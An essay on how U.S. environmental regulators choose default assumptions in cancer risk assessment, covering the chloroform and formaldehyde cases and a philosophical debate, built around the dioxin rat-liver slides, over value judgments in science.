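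McClellan and North's version gives the official more information and makes the choice of caution visible, but it requires scientists to agree on the 90 percent. The committee warned that such probabilities are subjective and that regulators had hardly tried to use them. McClellan and North knew of no major regulatory decision that had rested on the full analysis they recommended. Their approach also suits large decisions better than small ones, since an agency with 189 air pollutants to consider cannot debate probabilities for each. They accepted this and were content with simple conservative estimates for screening. The real disagreement was therefore about the relatively few chemicals that had been heavily researched and had a lot of money at stake.

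### Whether the defaults exaggerate risk

Critics of the EPA said its defaults had exaggerated environmental risks in general and wasted money on trivial ones. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, the White House budget office and an industry coalition all pointed out that conservative assumptions compound. If an assessor overstates the exposure, the potency and the length of exposure by a factor of 4 each, the final estimate is 64 times too high.

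Finkel replied that the EPA's procedures mixed conservative assumptions with neutral ones and some that understated the risk. He also used his argument about averages. When a quantity is uncertain enough, its 95th percentile is close to its average, so multiplying several upper limits together need not exaggerate the average risk. The lognormal formula shows how uncertain it has to be:

| Uncertainty in each step | Average, as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Overstatement after multiplying three 95th percentiles |
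|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 either way | 1.8 | 6.1 | 37 times the average |
| Factor of 10 either way | 14 | 44 | 30 times the average |
| Factor of 25 either way | 178 | 199 | 1.4 times the average |

The critics are therefore right about the accumulation unless each step is uncertain by roughly a factor of 25. But multiplying the medians can miss the average by even more in the other direction. If each of three steps is uncertain by a factor of 10, the result is about 2,800 times too low. Neither method gives a neutral answer, so an agency that wants one has to work out the whole distribution.

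An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody can ever show the EPA's estimates to be wrong. If the true risk were far smaller than the upper limit, or even zero, it would still lie within the limits. This is a fair complaint about estimates from animal tests alone, but studies of people can show that an estimate is too high. A study that finds no extra cancers in a large group of exposed people also sets an upper limit on the risk, and if that limit is lower than the EPA's figure, the figure is too high. Finkel recommended this kind of check and cited several comparisons with observations suggesting that the agency's estimates were not markedly conservative, though he admitted that the debate was far from resolved. Such a check is seldom possible at the low doses most people receive, for the same reason that studies of nuclear workers cannot settle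 what happens at 100 millirems.

Finkel conceded that conservatism can distort priorities. If an agency overestimates one chemical's risk by a factor of 100 and another's by only a factor of two, the agency may regulate the less dangerous one first. He suggested keeping the degree of caution roughly constant across assessments and using middle estimates when the goal is only to rank risks.

In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), the law professor Howard Latin warned that the demand for better science could weaken the protection of public health. Scientists customarily withhold judgment until they have strong evidence, and strong evidence about the effects of low doses may never arrive, so an agency that waits for it may leave people exposed. Latin concluded that social policy should influence the choice of risk estimates as much as it influences which risks to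 accept.

The strength of this argument depends on whether a strict limit is already in place. If so, people remain protected while scientists argue, but if the chemical is not yet regulated, the delay benefits its manufacturer. A default reduces the danger Latin described because it lets the agency act on the evidence it has, which gives anyone who wants a different answer a reason to hurry.

### Wilson's proposal to separate two kinds of assumption

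James Wilson of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, thought that the two appendices described different kinds of decision. In *Default and Inference Options* (1998), he proposed keeping "default option" for assumptions that an agency sets as policy, and using "inference option" for those that scientists set as their best estimate. The Red Book had used "inference option" more broadly, for any plausible way of bridging a gap in the evidence.

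Wilson argued that policy-based defaults suit decisions that an agency makes often, that have only two possible answers, and for which the values are settled in advance. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, decided on more than 100 food additives a year. Its staff approved an additive if a heavy consumer would take in less than the acceptable intake, which they usually derived with a safety factor of 100. They did not weigh costs against benefits, because Congress had in effect already done so. According to Wilson, senior officials who delegate such decisions want to limit what their staff can do, and fixed assumptions are one way to do that. The assumptions may be deliberately cautious, and staff should need strong evidence to depart from them.

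For large, unusual decisions, Wilson wanted assessors to start with scientific best estimates and revise them using what was known about the case. The same agency set limits for fewer than five food contaminants a year, and for those it did weigh safety against the cost and supply of food. An official weighing these factors needs to know how large the risk really is, and an estimate with caution already built in would be misleading.

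His distinction explains why both sides in 1994 could find examples in their favour, and it implies that an agency should work out what kind of decision it faces before choosing its assumptions. It helps less with the hardest default, the choice between a straight line and a threshold at low doses. Wilson compared scientific reasoning to Bayesian inference, in which one starts with a general belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. At low doses there is hardly any evidence, so the choice still rests largely on the starting assumption. If scientists are divided, the "best estimate" depends on which of them makes it. Wilson's scheme also does not settle Finkel's question of whether "best" should mean the average or the median.

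### The 2009 report and the EPA's later guidance

The EPA adopted neither appendix as its rule. Under its revised cancer guidelines of 2005, assessors would start with a critical analysis of all the available information, rather than start with a default and look for reasons to depart from it. They would use a default only if they needed one to deal with uncertainty or missing information. If they could not establish how a chemical causes cancer, they would normally still draw a straight line down to zero from a point near the lowest doses with observed effects.

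Another National Research Council committee examined this change in the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions* (2009). It supported a thorough look at the science but found the guidelines unclear about how far assessors had to go in evaluating the evidence before they could use a default. The committee feared that this could cause delay and undermine the defaults' credibility. Its concern was close to Latin's warning, since a company could always ask the agency to consider one more study.

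The committee wanted the EPA to keep its defaults, update them as science advanced, and replace one only when an alternative was "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. This position falls between the two 1994 appendices. The EPA would keep a default when the evidence was unclear, as Finkel wanted, but an alternative would not have to be conservative to replace it. The EPA would also state what evidence it needed to replace each default and, when it did replace one, show how the estimate changed. In the invented example, an official would then see both figures, 0.0001 and 0.01, and know which assumption produced each.

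The report also dealt with assumptions that the EPA had never stated. The 1994 committee had asked the agency to identify its "missing defaults", such as whether to treat every nickel compound as a carcinogen when only some had shown evidence of it. The 2009 committee regarded the lack of a stated default as an assumption in itself. If nobody has tested a chemical adequately, an assessor has no figure for its risk, and the agency in effect treats the risk as zero. In 1994, the EPA had cancer estimates for only 51 of the 189 hazardous air pollutants. Some of the other 138 may not cause cancer, but leaving them out of a total cancer risk assumes that none do. The committee wanted the EPA to replace these unstated assumptions with explicit defaults.

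Another unstated assumption was that people are equally susceptible to carcinogens. The National Academy of Sciences committee proposed assuming instead that a person at the 95th percentile of sensitivity is 10 to 50 times as sensitive as the median person. If sensitivity follows the lognormal distribution the committee recommended, and risk is proportional to sensitivity, the average risk in a population would be about 3 to 17 times the median person's. This supports Finkel's claim that some of the EPA's assumptions understate risk. The committee also wanted the agency to assume linearity for harmful effects other than cancer too, unless the agency could show that people's existing exposures and diseases were unlikely to contribute much to the risk.

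The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) reports that the 2009 committee still kept the Red Book's conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. The committee considered it imperative, the report says, that officials' preferences not inappropriately influence the assessments they use.

The EPA has since made some of its more mundane defaults easier to find. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency put online the values it uses to estimate workers' exposure to new chemicals and releases into the environment. They include the type of container used to transport a chemical and the amount of residue left in equipment before cleaning. The agency uses these values when it has no specific information about a chemical or when that information is undocumented.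 A manufacturer can usually send the EPA records of the containers it uses, but it has no comparable way to settle whether its product has a threshold.

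## Chloroform and formaldehyde: what happens when a default is changed

In 1998, the EPA concluded from new evidence that chloroform has a threshold, but it kept a drinking water goal based on the linear default and lost in court. For formaldehyde, officials dropped some of the agency's usual cautious assumptions in 1982 and proposed to drop others in 2025, each time about a year after a new president took office. An agency may change a default because it has learned more about the chemical, or because its leaders want to be more or less cautious. Both happened in these cases, and officials usually described the change as a matter of science.

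### Chloroform in drinking water

Water companies add chlorine to kill microbes, and the chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water to form chloroform. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to set a goal and an enforceable limit for such a contaminant. The goal is the level at which no known or anticipated harm occurs, with an adequate margin of safety, and the limit must be as close to the goal as is feasible. Under the linear default, the goal for a carcinogen is zero. The EPA proposed zero for chloroform in 1994 because it had no data that suggested a threshold.

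The case for a threshold came from how chloroform causes tumours. In a National Cancer Institute test in the 1970s, mice given chloroform in corn oil by stomach tube developed liver tumours. In a later experiment, mice that took in similar daily amounts with their drinking water did not. The liver turns chloroform into a substance that kills cells, and the surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones. A mutation can arise or spread with each division. A large dose taken all at once kills many cells, while the same amount spread over a day may kill hardly any. If chloroform causes cancer only in this way, a dose too small to kill cells causes no cancer.

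An expert panel convened under the EPA's auspices concluded that chloroform was likely to cause cancer in people above a certain range of doses and unlikely to do so below it. In March 1998, the EPA agreed, although it acknowledged that nobody had established the precise mechanism. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion based on cancer risk, which included a thousandfold margin below the highest safe dose implied by the animal studies. It then proposed a stricter goal of 300 parts per billion because chloroform can harm the liver in other ways at lower doses.

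The EPA's standard assumptions reproduce the lower figure. Take an acceptable intake of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks 2 litres of water a day. If 80 percent of the person's chloroform comes from drinking water, the goal is

0.01 × 70 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 0.28 milligrams per litre,

or about 300 parts per billion. The EPA was also considering a share of 20 percent, which gives 70. The choice of curve mattered more. At a waste site in California, the EPA had used the linear model to set a cleanup goal of 6 parts per billion, which it equated with a cancer risk of one in a million. By the same calculation, water with 300 parts per billion carries a risk of 50 in a million, whereas under the threshold model it carries none.

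In December 1998, the EPA set the goal at zero after all. It said that the science behind the threshold approach was "well founded", but that it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy. It said it could not do so before a deadline set by Congress. Chemical manufacturers sued because they worried that a goal of zero could raise their cleanup costs at waste sites. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, intervened in the case.

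### What the appeals court held

The manufacturers won their case, *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.*, in the D.C. Circuit in 2000. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to use the "best available" peer-reviewed science whenever it bases an action on science. The judges held that "available" meant available when the agency acts. Later research could always contradict current evidence, so the EPA could not reject its own findings just because its advisers had not yet reported.

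The EPA had also argued that a goal above zero would set an important precedent. The judges replied that the result would be new but would follow existing policy, since the agency's own guidelines called for dropping the linear default when there was adequate evidence of a threshold. The EPA's lawyer had conceded that a goal based on the science would lie between 70 and 300 parts per billion. The court said that uncertainty within that range might justify choosing 70, but could not justify a number outside it. When the EPA described zero as an "interim risk management decision", the judges dismissed this as "semantic somersaults", because the Act covers interim actions too.

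The court enforced the EPA's own rule for departing from the linear default. It did not rule against conservative defaults, and the manufacturers had accepted the linear default for chemicals about which less is known. The Act leaves room for caution, and the EPA might have argued openly that it needed a goal of zero as a margin of safety. But that argument would have been hard to make after the agency had found a threshold and already built in a thousandfold margin.

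In a draft report released on the day of the oral argument, the Science Advisory Board called the threshold approach scientifically reasonable. Two weeks later, the EPA stopped defending its decision. It then removed the zero goal from its regulations, and in 2006 it set a goal of 70 parts per billion, the bottom of the range its lawyer had conceded. The dispute did not affect the enforceable limit, which covers chloroform and three related chemicals together, so tap water changed little, if at all.

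New evidence therefore explains why the EPA accepted a threshold for chloroform, but not why it returned to zero in December 1998, since the agency cited no finding against the threshold. Even the scientific part required some judgment, because somebody had to decide that the evidence was good enough without a proven mechanism.

### Formaldehyde: the rat tumours and the 1982 decision

Manufacturers use formaldehyde, a gas, in glues, pressed wood and plastics, and in the 1970s builders also used it in foam insulation. Around 1980, the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, a laboratory funded by chemical companies, reported that rats that breathed formaldehyde developed nasal cancer. William Kerns and colleagues published the full results in 1983. They had exposed groups of about 240 rats for six hours a day, five days a week, for up to two years.

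| Concentration (parts per million) | Rats with nasal carcinomas | Number predicted by a straight line from the top dose |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | 103 | 103 |
| 5.6 | 2 | 40 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results clearly rule out a straight line from the highest dose to zero, but not one from the middle dose to zero. The second line predicts 0.7 tumours at 2 parts per million, so there is about an even chance of seeing none. An assessor could treat the study as evidence of a threshold or of a small risk at every dose above zero. Exposures at work were not far below those in the experiment. The legal limit for American workers at the time was an average of 3 parts per million over a working day, more than half the concentration at which two rats had developed cancer.

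In November 1980, a panel of federal scientists concluded that formaldehyde should be presumed to pose a cancer risk to people. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA to give priority to a chemical that may present a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, and the agency's staff recommended giving formaldehyde that priority. In February 1982, John Todhunter, whom President Ronald Reagan had appointed to run the EPA's toxic substances office, rejected the recommendation.

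The EPA had normally relied on clear results in animals, but Todhunter gave more weight to the lack of clear evidence in people and to the possibility that rats are unusually sensitive. He also considered the risk at ordinary exposures low and interpreted the priority provision as meant for unusually serious cases. Each position was arguable, but the rat study's results remained valid, and the main change was in how much evidence of danger the agency required.

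The EPA reversed the decision in 1984, after Ruckelshaus returned, and gave priority to the risks to garment workers and residents of manufactured homes. In 1987, it classified formaldehyde as a probable human carcinogen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration lowered the workplace limit to 1 part per million that year and to 0.75 in 1992.

### The 2024 assessment and the 2025 proposal

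In August 2024, the EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses chemical hazards for the whole agency, completed a new assessment of inhaled formaldehyde. It was 926 pages long and 35 years in the making, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA's Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*. IRIS concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in people, and kept the linear model. It used data on upper-throat cancer in workers to estimate that each microgram of formaldehyde per cubic metre of air adds about 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime cancer risk. It also set a level of 7 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 0.006 parts per million, to protect people from other effects of lifelong exposure. The EPA's toxic substances office used the IRIS values in a January 2025 evaluation, which found that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk to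 health.

Under President Donald Trump, the same office proposed to drop both IRIS values. The EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum*, a notice published on 3 December 2025, gives the office's reasoning. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and nose at concentrations too low to damage cells. In rats, the lining of the nose begins to produce extra cells at about 2 parts per million, but long exposure at 1 part per million has no such effect. In the office's view, cancer follows prolonged cell damage, as with chloroform, so a limit that prevents irritation will also prevent cancer. The office would therefore set one concentration for exposures of any length, with no separate estimate of cancer risk.

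| | Evaluation published in January 2025 | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting concentration for short exposures | 0.5 parts per million | 0.3 parts per million |
| Safety factor for differences among people | 3 | 1 |
| Concentration above which short exposures raise concern | 0.17 parts per million | 0.3 parts per million |
| Level for lifelong exposure, effects other than cancer | About 0.006 parts per million | 0.3 parts per million |
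| Lifetime cancer risk from constant exposure to 0.3 parts per million | About 4 in 1,000 | None expected |

The draft raises the concentration that the EPA would accept for short exposures by 80 percent, because it removes the safety factor, even though it lowers the starting concentration. For lifelong exposure, the accepted concentration rises about fiftyfold. These are benchmarks for judging risk, and the workplace limit of 0.75 parts per million stays in force.

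The office had scientific support. At its request, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals reviewed the evidence and reported in August 2024 that most of the information presented to it favoured a threshold. Many members thought the IRIS cancer estimate did not account for all the data. For effects other than cancer, the Human Studies Review Board, another group of outside advisers, preferred experiments on volunteers in sealed chambers to the household survey IRIS had used in its draft. The office also cited Health Canada and the World Health Organization, which had favoured a threshold approach years earlier.

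The evidence for a threshold is nevertheless weaker than it was for chloroform, which does not seem to damage genetic material directly. Formaldehyde does, and according to the news organisation ProPublica, earlier administrations of both parties told EPA scientists to assume that carcinogens of this type are dangerous even in small amounts. The advisory committee answered that cell damage is the main cause of the tumours, and that preventing it would also protect people from any other cause. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has concluded that formaldehyde also causes leukaemia, but the advisory committee thought that hardly any inhaled formaldehyde gets beyond the tissues it first touches. If formaldehyde does cause leukaemia, a limit based on irritation of the eyes and nose may not protect the bone marrow.

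The choice of safety factor was even less purely scientific. The review board had advised that no factor was necessary, and the advisory committee had suggested either 1 or 3. A factor of 3 would have given a limit of 0.1 parts per million, stricter than before, instead of 0.3. The office chose 1, partly because experiments had found young adults more sensitive to irritation than older people. But in one of those experiments, unusually sensitive volunteers reported more irritation when the air contained 0.3 parts per million with short peaks of 0.6. The EPA's own summary of another experiment records discomfort at a constant 0.24 parts per million after the first two hours. A factor of 1 leaves no margin for unusually sensitive people.

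Little of the evidence was new in December 2025. The four experiments on volunteers date from 1983 to 2013, and both groups of advisers had reported before the agency finished the evaluation it now wants to change. The office says that between January 2021 and January 2025, its leaders had told staff to rely on the IRIS values. Research on how formaldehyde causes tumours had advanced a great deal since Todhunter's decision in 1982, giving scientists better reasons to consider a threshold. But the two recent documents differ because the agency's leaders chose to follow different scientists and wanted a different margin.

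Critics see industry influence in the draft. *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), from UCSF PRHE, a health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that the draft closely follows comments from May 2024 by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) adds that former lobbyists and lawyers for the chemical industry now oversee the EPA's policy on toxic substances, and predicts that the agency will treat other carcinogens the same way. These facts are a reason to read the draft sceptically, but they do not show that it is wrong, especially as the outside advisers had reached similar conclusions under the previous administration.

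The immediate effects would be modest. Five uses of formaldehyde, including lawn and garden products and recycling, would no longer count as dangerous for workers to inhale, but they would stay on the EPA's list because of the risk to skin. The agency still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk and says it will propose restrictions. The draft matters mainly because it would determine how strict those restrictions have to be. Public comment closed on 2 February 2026, and the EPA had apparently not made a final decision by late that year. NRDC still described the change as unfinished in October, and National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) mentions formaldehyde only in connection with updated standards for wood products.

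### Wagner's "science charade"

The law professor Wendy Wagner described this pattern in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). She argued that agencies exaggerate how much science contributes to limits on toxic substances, and so avoid responsibility for the policy choices involved. She started from Weinberg's idea of trans-science, which implies that an agency must settle some questions about a carcinogen by policy. The agency's scientists may make these policy choices without noticing, but Wagner thought officials often knew they were being made and concealed it.

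Wagner blamed incentives more than dishonesty. Judges tend to defer to an agency on technical questions, and they may strike down a rule that seems to lack scientific support. A politician who attributes a decision to science attracts less blame than one who admits to weighing jobs against cancer cases. Members of the public can seldom dispute a toxicologist's findings, even if they might challenge a value judgment. As a result, she argued, agencies spend years looking for scientific answers that do not exist, and voters cannot tell what their government has decided on their behalf. She wanted agencies to state which parts of a decision are science and which are policy, and courts to stop penalising agencies that do so.

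An early example comes from opponents of the EPA's defaults. *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions* (Barnard, McClellan and Morgan, 2001) traces the defaults to a pesticide hearing in the 1970s, where a government scientist's testimony reduced knowledge about cancer to a set of general principles. In a later case, about the pesticide mirex, EPA lawyers asked the hearing officer to accept the principles as established facts that needed no further proof. He refused, but the agency built the same concept into its 1976 guidelines. Barnard and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since they wanted the new Bush administration to limit the use of defaults, and one of them had been president of the institute that ran the formaldehyde study. Their example still supports Wagner, because a principle such as relying on animal tests is partly a policy of caution.

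The courts have given agencies reason to behave as Wagner described, because an agency that admits to filling a scientific gap with policy invites a court to overturn its rule. In 1982, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned formaldehyde foam insulation, relying largely on the rat study for its estimate of cancer risk. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban the next year, partly because it objected to a precise estimate based on a single experiment with about 240 rats. In September 2026, the same court struck down an EPA rule that banned most uses of the solvent methylene chloride. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026) reports that the judges found the agency had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence.

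Chloroform only partly fits Wagner's argument. The EPA was reluctant to abandon a long-standing cautious policy and presented its reluctance as a need for more scientific review. But it also announced that the science favoured a threshold, which an agency intent on hiding a policy choice would be unlikely to do. The court used that announcement against the EPA. Other officials could draw the unfortunate lesson that an agency wanting to keep a conservative default is safer if it says the evidence for a threshold is insufficient. The default then stays in place, and judges are less likely to intervene.

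Formaldehyde fits better. Todhunter presented a demand for stronger proof as an assessment of the evidence. The 2025 notice refers repeatedly to the best available science and to an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", although one of its most important choices was between two safety factors, both of which the advisers had considered acceptable. The Toxic Substances Control Act encourages this by requiring the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. An official who thinks that a strict limit would cost too much cannot say so at that stage, but can argue that the chemical is less dangerous than others believe. Opponents of the draft face the same incentive, and the California Attorney General accuses the EPA of abandoning the best available science.

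Even so, the notice is more open than Wagner's account would suggest. The office calls its reasons "science and science policy", identifies each number it changed and names the advisers who disagreed with IRIS. But it doesn't say how cautious it means to be. It could do so by reporting that constant lifetime exposure to 0.3 parts per million would cause about 4 cancers per 1,000 people if IRIS is right and none if the advisers are, and then explaining why it is willing to accept that risk.

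## Dioxin and the rat-liver slides: do values enter before policy does?

In the disputes over chloroform and formaldehyde, scientists and officials argued mainly about what tumours in animals meant for people. Over dioxin, pathologists also disagreed about how many tumours the animals had. They examined the same rat-liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported very different counts. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used this case to argue that scientists have to make ethical judgments while doing the science, before any official sets policy.

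### Three readings of the same slides

The slides came from the first long-term study of whether dioxin causes cancer, which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, to three groups of 50 male and 50 female rats for two years, close to a rat's natural lifespan. The daily doses were 1, 10 or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight, and a control group received none. They then dissected the animals and mounted tissue samples on slides. Liver tumours increased in females but not in males, and regulators relied heavily on the findings from the female livers when they set limits for dioxin in the environment.

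Dow's team made the first count. In 1980, Robert Squire read the slides again for the EPA, which wanted an independent review. In 1990, the paper industry asked for a third reading, and the contractor PATHCO assembled seven pathologists to do it. They used diagnostic criteria that specialists had drawn up in the mid-1980s to make such judgments clearer. The seven still disagreed and decided by majority vote, though a published account of their work described agreement among four of them as consensus.

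The first four rows of the table give the numbers of female rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, as Douglas reports them. The last three rows are a rough calculation from those counts, assuming that people and rats run the same risk at the same dose per kilogram.

| | 1978, Dow | 1980, Squire for the EPA | 1990, seven pathologists for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dioxin | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
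| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |
| Added tumour rate at 10 nanograms | 30% | 35% | 16% |
| Daily dose with a one-in-a-million risk, on a straight line from 10 nanograms to zero (picograms per kilogram) | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| Daily dose by the threshold method, with a safety factor of 100 (picograms per kilogram) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

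The three readings agree that dioxin causes liver tumours in female rats. In each, tumours were significantly more common at 10 and 100 nanograms than in controls, and no more common at 1 nanogram. The EPA's draft chapter *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003) makes the same point about the lowest dose with a detectable effect. The readings disagree about how potent dioxin is. On the straight-line assumption, Squire's count makes it about 2.3 times as potent as the 1990 count does.

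The choice of curve matters far more. In this calculation, the threshold method permits 160 to 350 times as much dioxin as the straight line, and it gives the same answer for all three readings because it depends only on the highest dose without a detectable effect. In practice, according to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, including the United States. Even so, a twofold change in the estimate can affect the law. Maine, for example, relaxed its limit after the 1990 reading.

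The EPA's reviewer found the most tumours overall, and the paper industry's pathologists found the fewest. Their sympathies may have influenced the counts, but the 1990 team also used different criteria, and we can't tell from the counts how much each factor contributed to the difference.

### From Rudner's argument to Douglas's

Douglas's argument extends one that the philosopher Richard Rudner made in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner pointed out that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. In 1965, Carl Hempel named this problem inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The first three steps below are Rudner's, and the rest are Douglas's.

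1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one may be wrong.
2. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
3. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so scientists make value judgments as scientists.
4. Scientists also make uncertain choices at earlier stages, such as when they set a level of statistical significance, classify a slide or choose a dose-response model.
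5. Officials often never learn of these earlier choices, so they cannot weigh the possible errors themselves.
6. Scientists have the same duty as other people to consider the harm that their mistakes might foreseeably cause.
7. Therefore, when a wrong choice could harm people or waste money, good scientific reasoning has to include ethical and social values.

Douglas allows scientists to use values only to decide how much evidence is enough. They must not conclude that dioxin is harmless just because that would be convenient. Values hardly matter when the chance of error is negligible or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the laboratory, as in some research on beams of atoms.

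Her most original example is the rat-liver slides. A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will miss some tumours and make dioxin look safer than it is. Classifying them all as tumours will make it look more dangerous. The obvious remedy is not to tell pathologists which dose each rat received. If they then count too many tumours, they should do so equally in every group, and the difference between dosed and undosed rats should stay about the same.

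But hiding the doses could not work fully here, because the two higher doses had damaged the liver in ways pathologists could recognise. The ambiguous growths were also concentrated at those doses. Between the 1980 and 1990 readings, the tumour rate fell by 16 percentage points in the control group, but by 36 points at 10 nanograms and 34 points at 100. How strictly a pathologist classified growths therefore changed the apparent effect of dioxin, even if the pathologist did not intend it to. Douglas claims that the pathologists should have thought about the consequences of error, but she does not show that any of them actually thought about public health or the paper industry's costs.

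Her third example, the choice between a threshold and a straight line, depends on the same slides. Dioxin promotes the growth of cells that are already abnormal, but does not seem to damage genetic material directly. In the 1990 reading, all 18 tumours at the highest dose and 8 of the 9 at the middle dose were in livers that showed signs of poisoning. If poisoning causes the tumours, as it does with chloroform, a dose too small to poison the liver should be safe.

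Opponents of a threshold replied that groups of 50 rats are too small to reveal a 1 percent increase in tumours. Other evidence also supports them. The EPA draft notes that high doses also damaged male rats' livers without causing tumours there, so poisoning cannot be the whole explanation. A separate government study found a significant increase in thyroid tumours in male rats at 1.4 nanograms per kilogram per day, close to the dose that had seemed harmless in Dow's study. Douglas finds both interpretations plausible and concludes that scientists have to consider which mistake would be worse before adopting either interpretation.

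### The cut-off for treating a substance as harmful

A short calculation makes Rudner's second step precise. Let p be the probability that a substance is harmful, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a missed hazard. Treating the substance as harmful is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_fp. Treating it as harmless has an expected cost of pC_fn. Someone who wants the lower expected cost should treat the substance as harmful when pC_fn is greater than (1 − p)C_fp, which means when

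p > C_fp/(C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting when the probability of a hazard, p, exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The cut-off is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 percent if a missed hazard is 99 times as bad. Toxicologists can supply evidence about p, but experiments on rats can't determine how many wasted dollars are as bad as one cancer.

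Suppose a pathologist finds 20 borderline growths and thinks each has a 30 percent chance of being a tumour. If the pathologist considers a missed tumour nine times as bad as a false one, the cut-off is 10 percent and all 20 count as tumours. If the pathologist considers the two mistakes equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent and none do. The expected number of tumours is 6, but neither cut-off gives that count. Such cut-offs tell people how to act on a probability, but using them to classify evidence distorts the count.

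### Jeffrey's reply: report probabilities

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis requires values, but denied that scientists should do either. He proposed that they report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to pet monkeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance that the batch is contaminated. If infecting children is 10,000 times as bad as throwing away good vaccine, the doctor should discard any batch with more than about a 0.01 percent chance of contamination, including this one. If infecting monkeys is only 20 times as bad, the cut-off is nearly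 5 percent and the vet should use the batch. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for everyone misleads one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would give the vet the wrong advice. McClellan and North later made a similar objection to reporting only one cautious estimate of a cancer risk.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 percent, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

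Rudner's answer proves less than he wanted. A scientist who does not know whether the reader is a doctor or a vet cannot shade the number in a way that helps both. A scientist who is unsure of the probability itself, and thinks 5 and 15 percent equally likely, can report an overall probability of 10 percent and add that more research might change it. Still, somebody has to decide when to stop checking the figure. Further tests cost money and delay the decision, and how many are worthwhile depends partly on what is at stake.

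Douglas has a better answer to Jeffrey, which is that scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report. An official who receives a table of tumour counts cannot tell from it which growths were borderline. Douglas makes the same point against the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wanted the people who apply science to worry about the consequences. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks these advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results.

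### MacGillivray's defence of value-neutral assessment

The risk researcher Brian MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argued that the whole debate rests on a misunderstanding of what risk assessors do. According to MacGillivray, assessors mainly estimate quantities, because most regulators now want to know how large a risk is and what would happen if they acted. Assessors test hypotheses only as one line of evidence among several. Philosophers usually imagine a scientist deciding whether to reject a null hypothesis, such as the claim that a chemical has no effect, which suited laws that banned any additive found to cause cancer. MacGillivray also points out that a significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, not the probability that the substance is harmful, so a 5 percent significance level cannot replace the cut-off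 in the formula.

The dioxin counts partly support him. All three readings of the slides led to the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but to different estimates of the size of the effect. Estimating that size requires a tumour count, so assessors must still decide how to classify borderline growths, even if they do not test null hypotheses.

MacGillivray's separate answer to that problem is that assessors should aim only to describe reality accurately and should show the results under every plausible choice of data and model. For dioxin, an assessor could report all three readings of the slides, which put the dose for a one-in-a-million risk between 0.028 and 0.064 picograms under a straight-line model, along with the threshold result of 10. Officials would then use these figures in a separate analysis that openly assigns values to health and money. MacGillivray concedes that assessors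 can rarely describe every source of uncertainty formally, and that trying takes time and money that a small decision may not justify.

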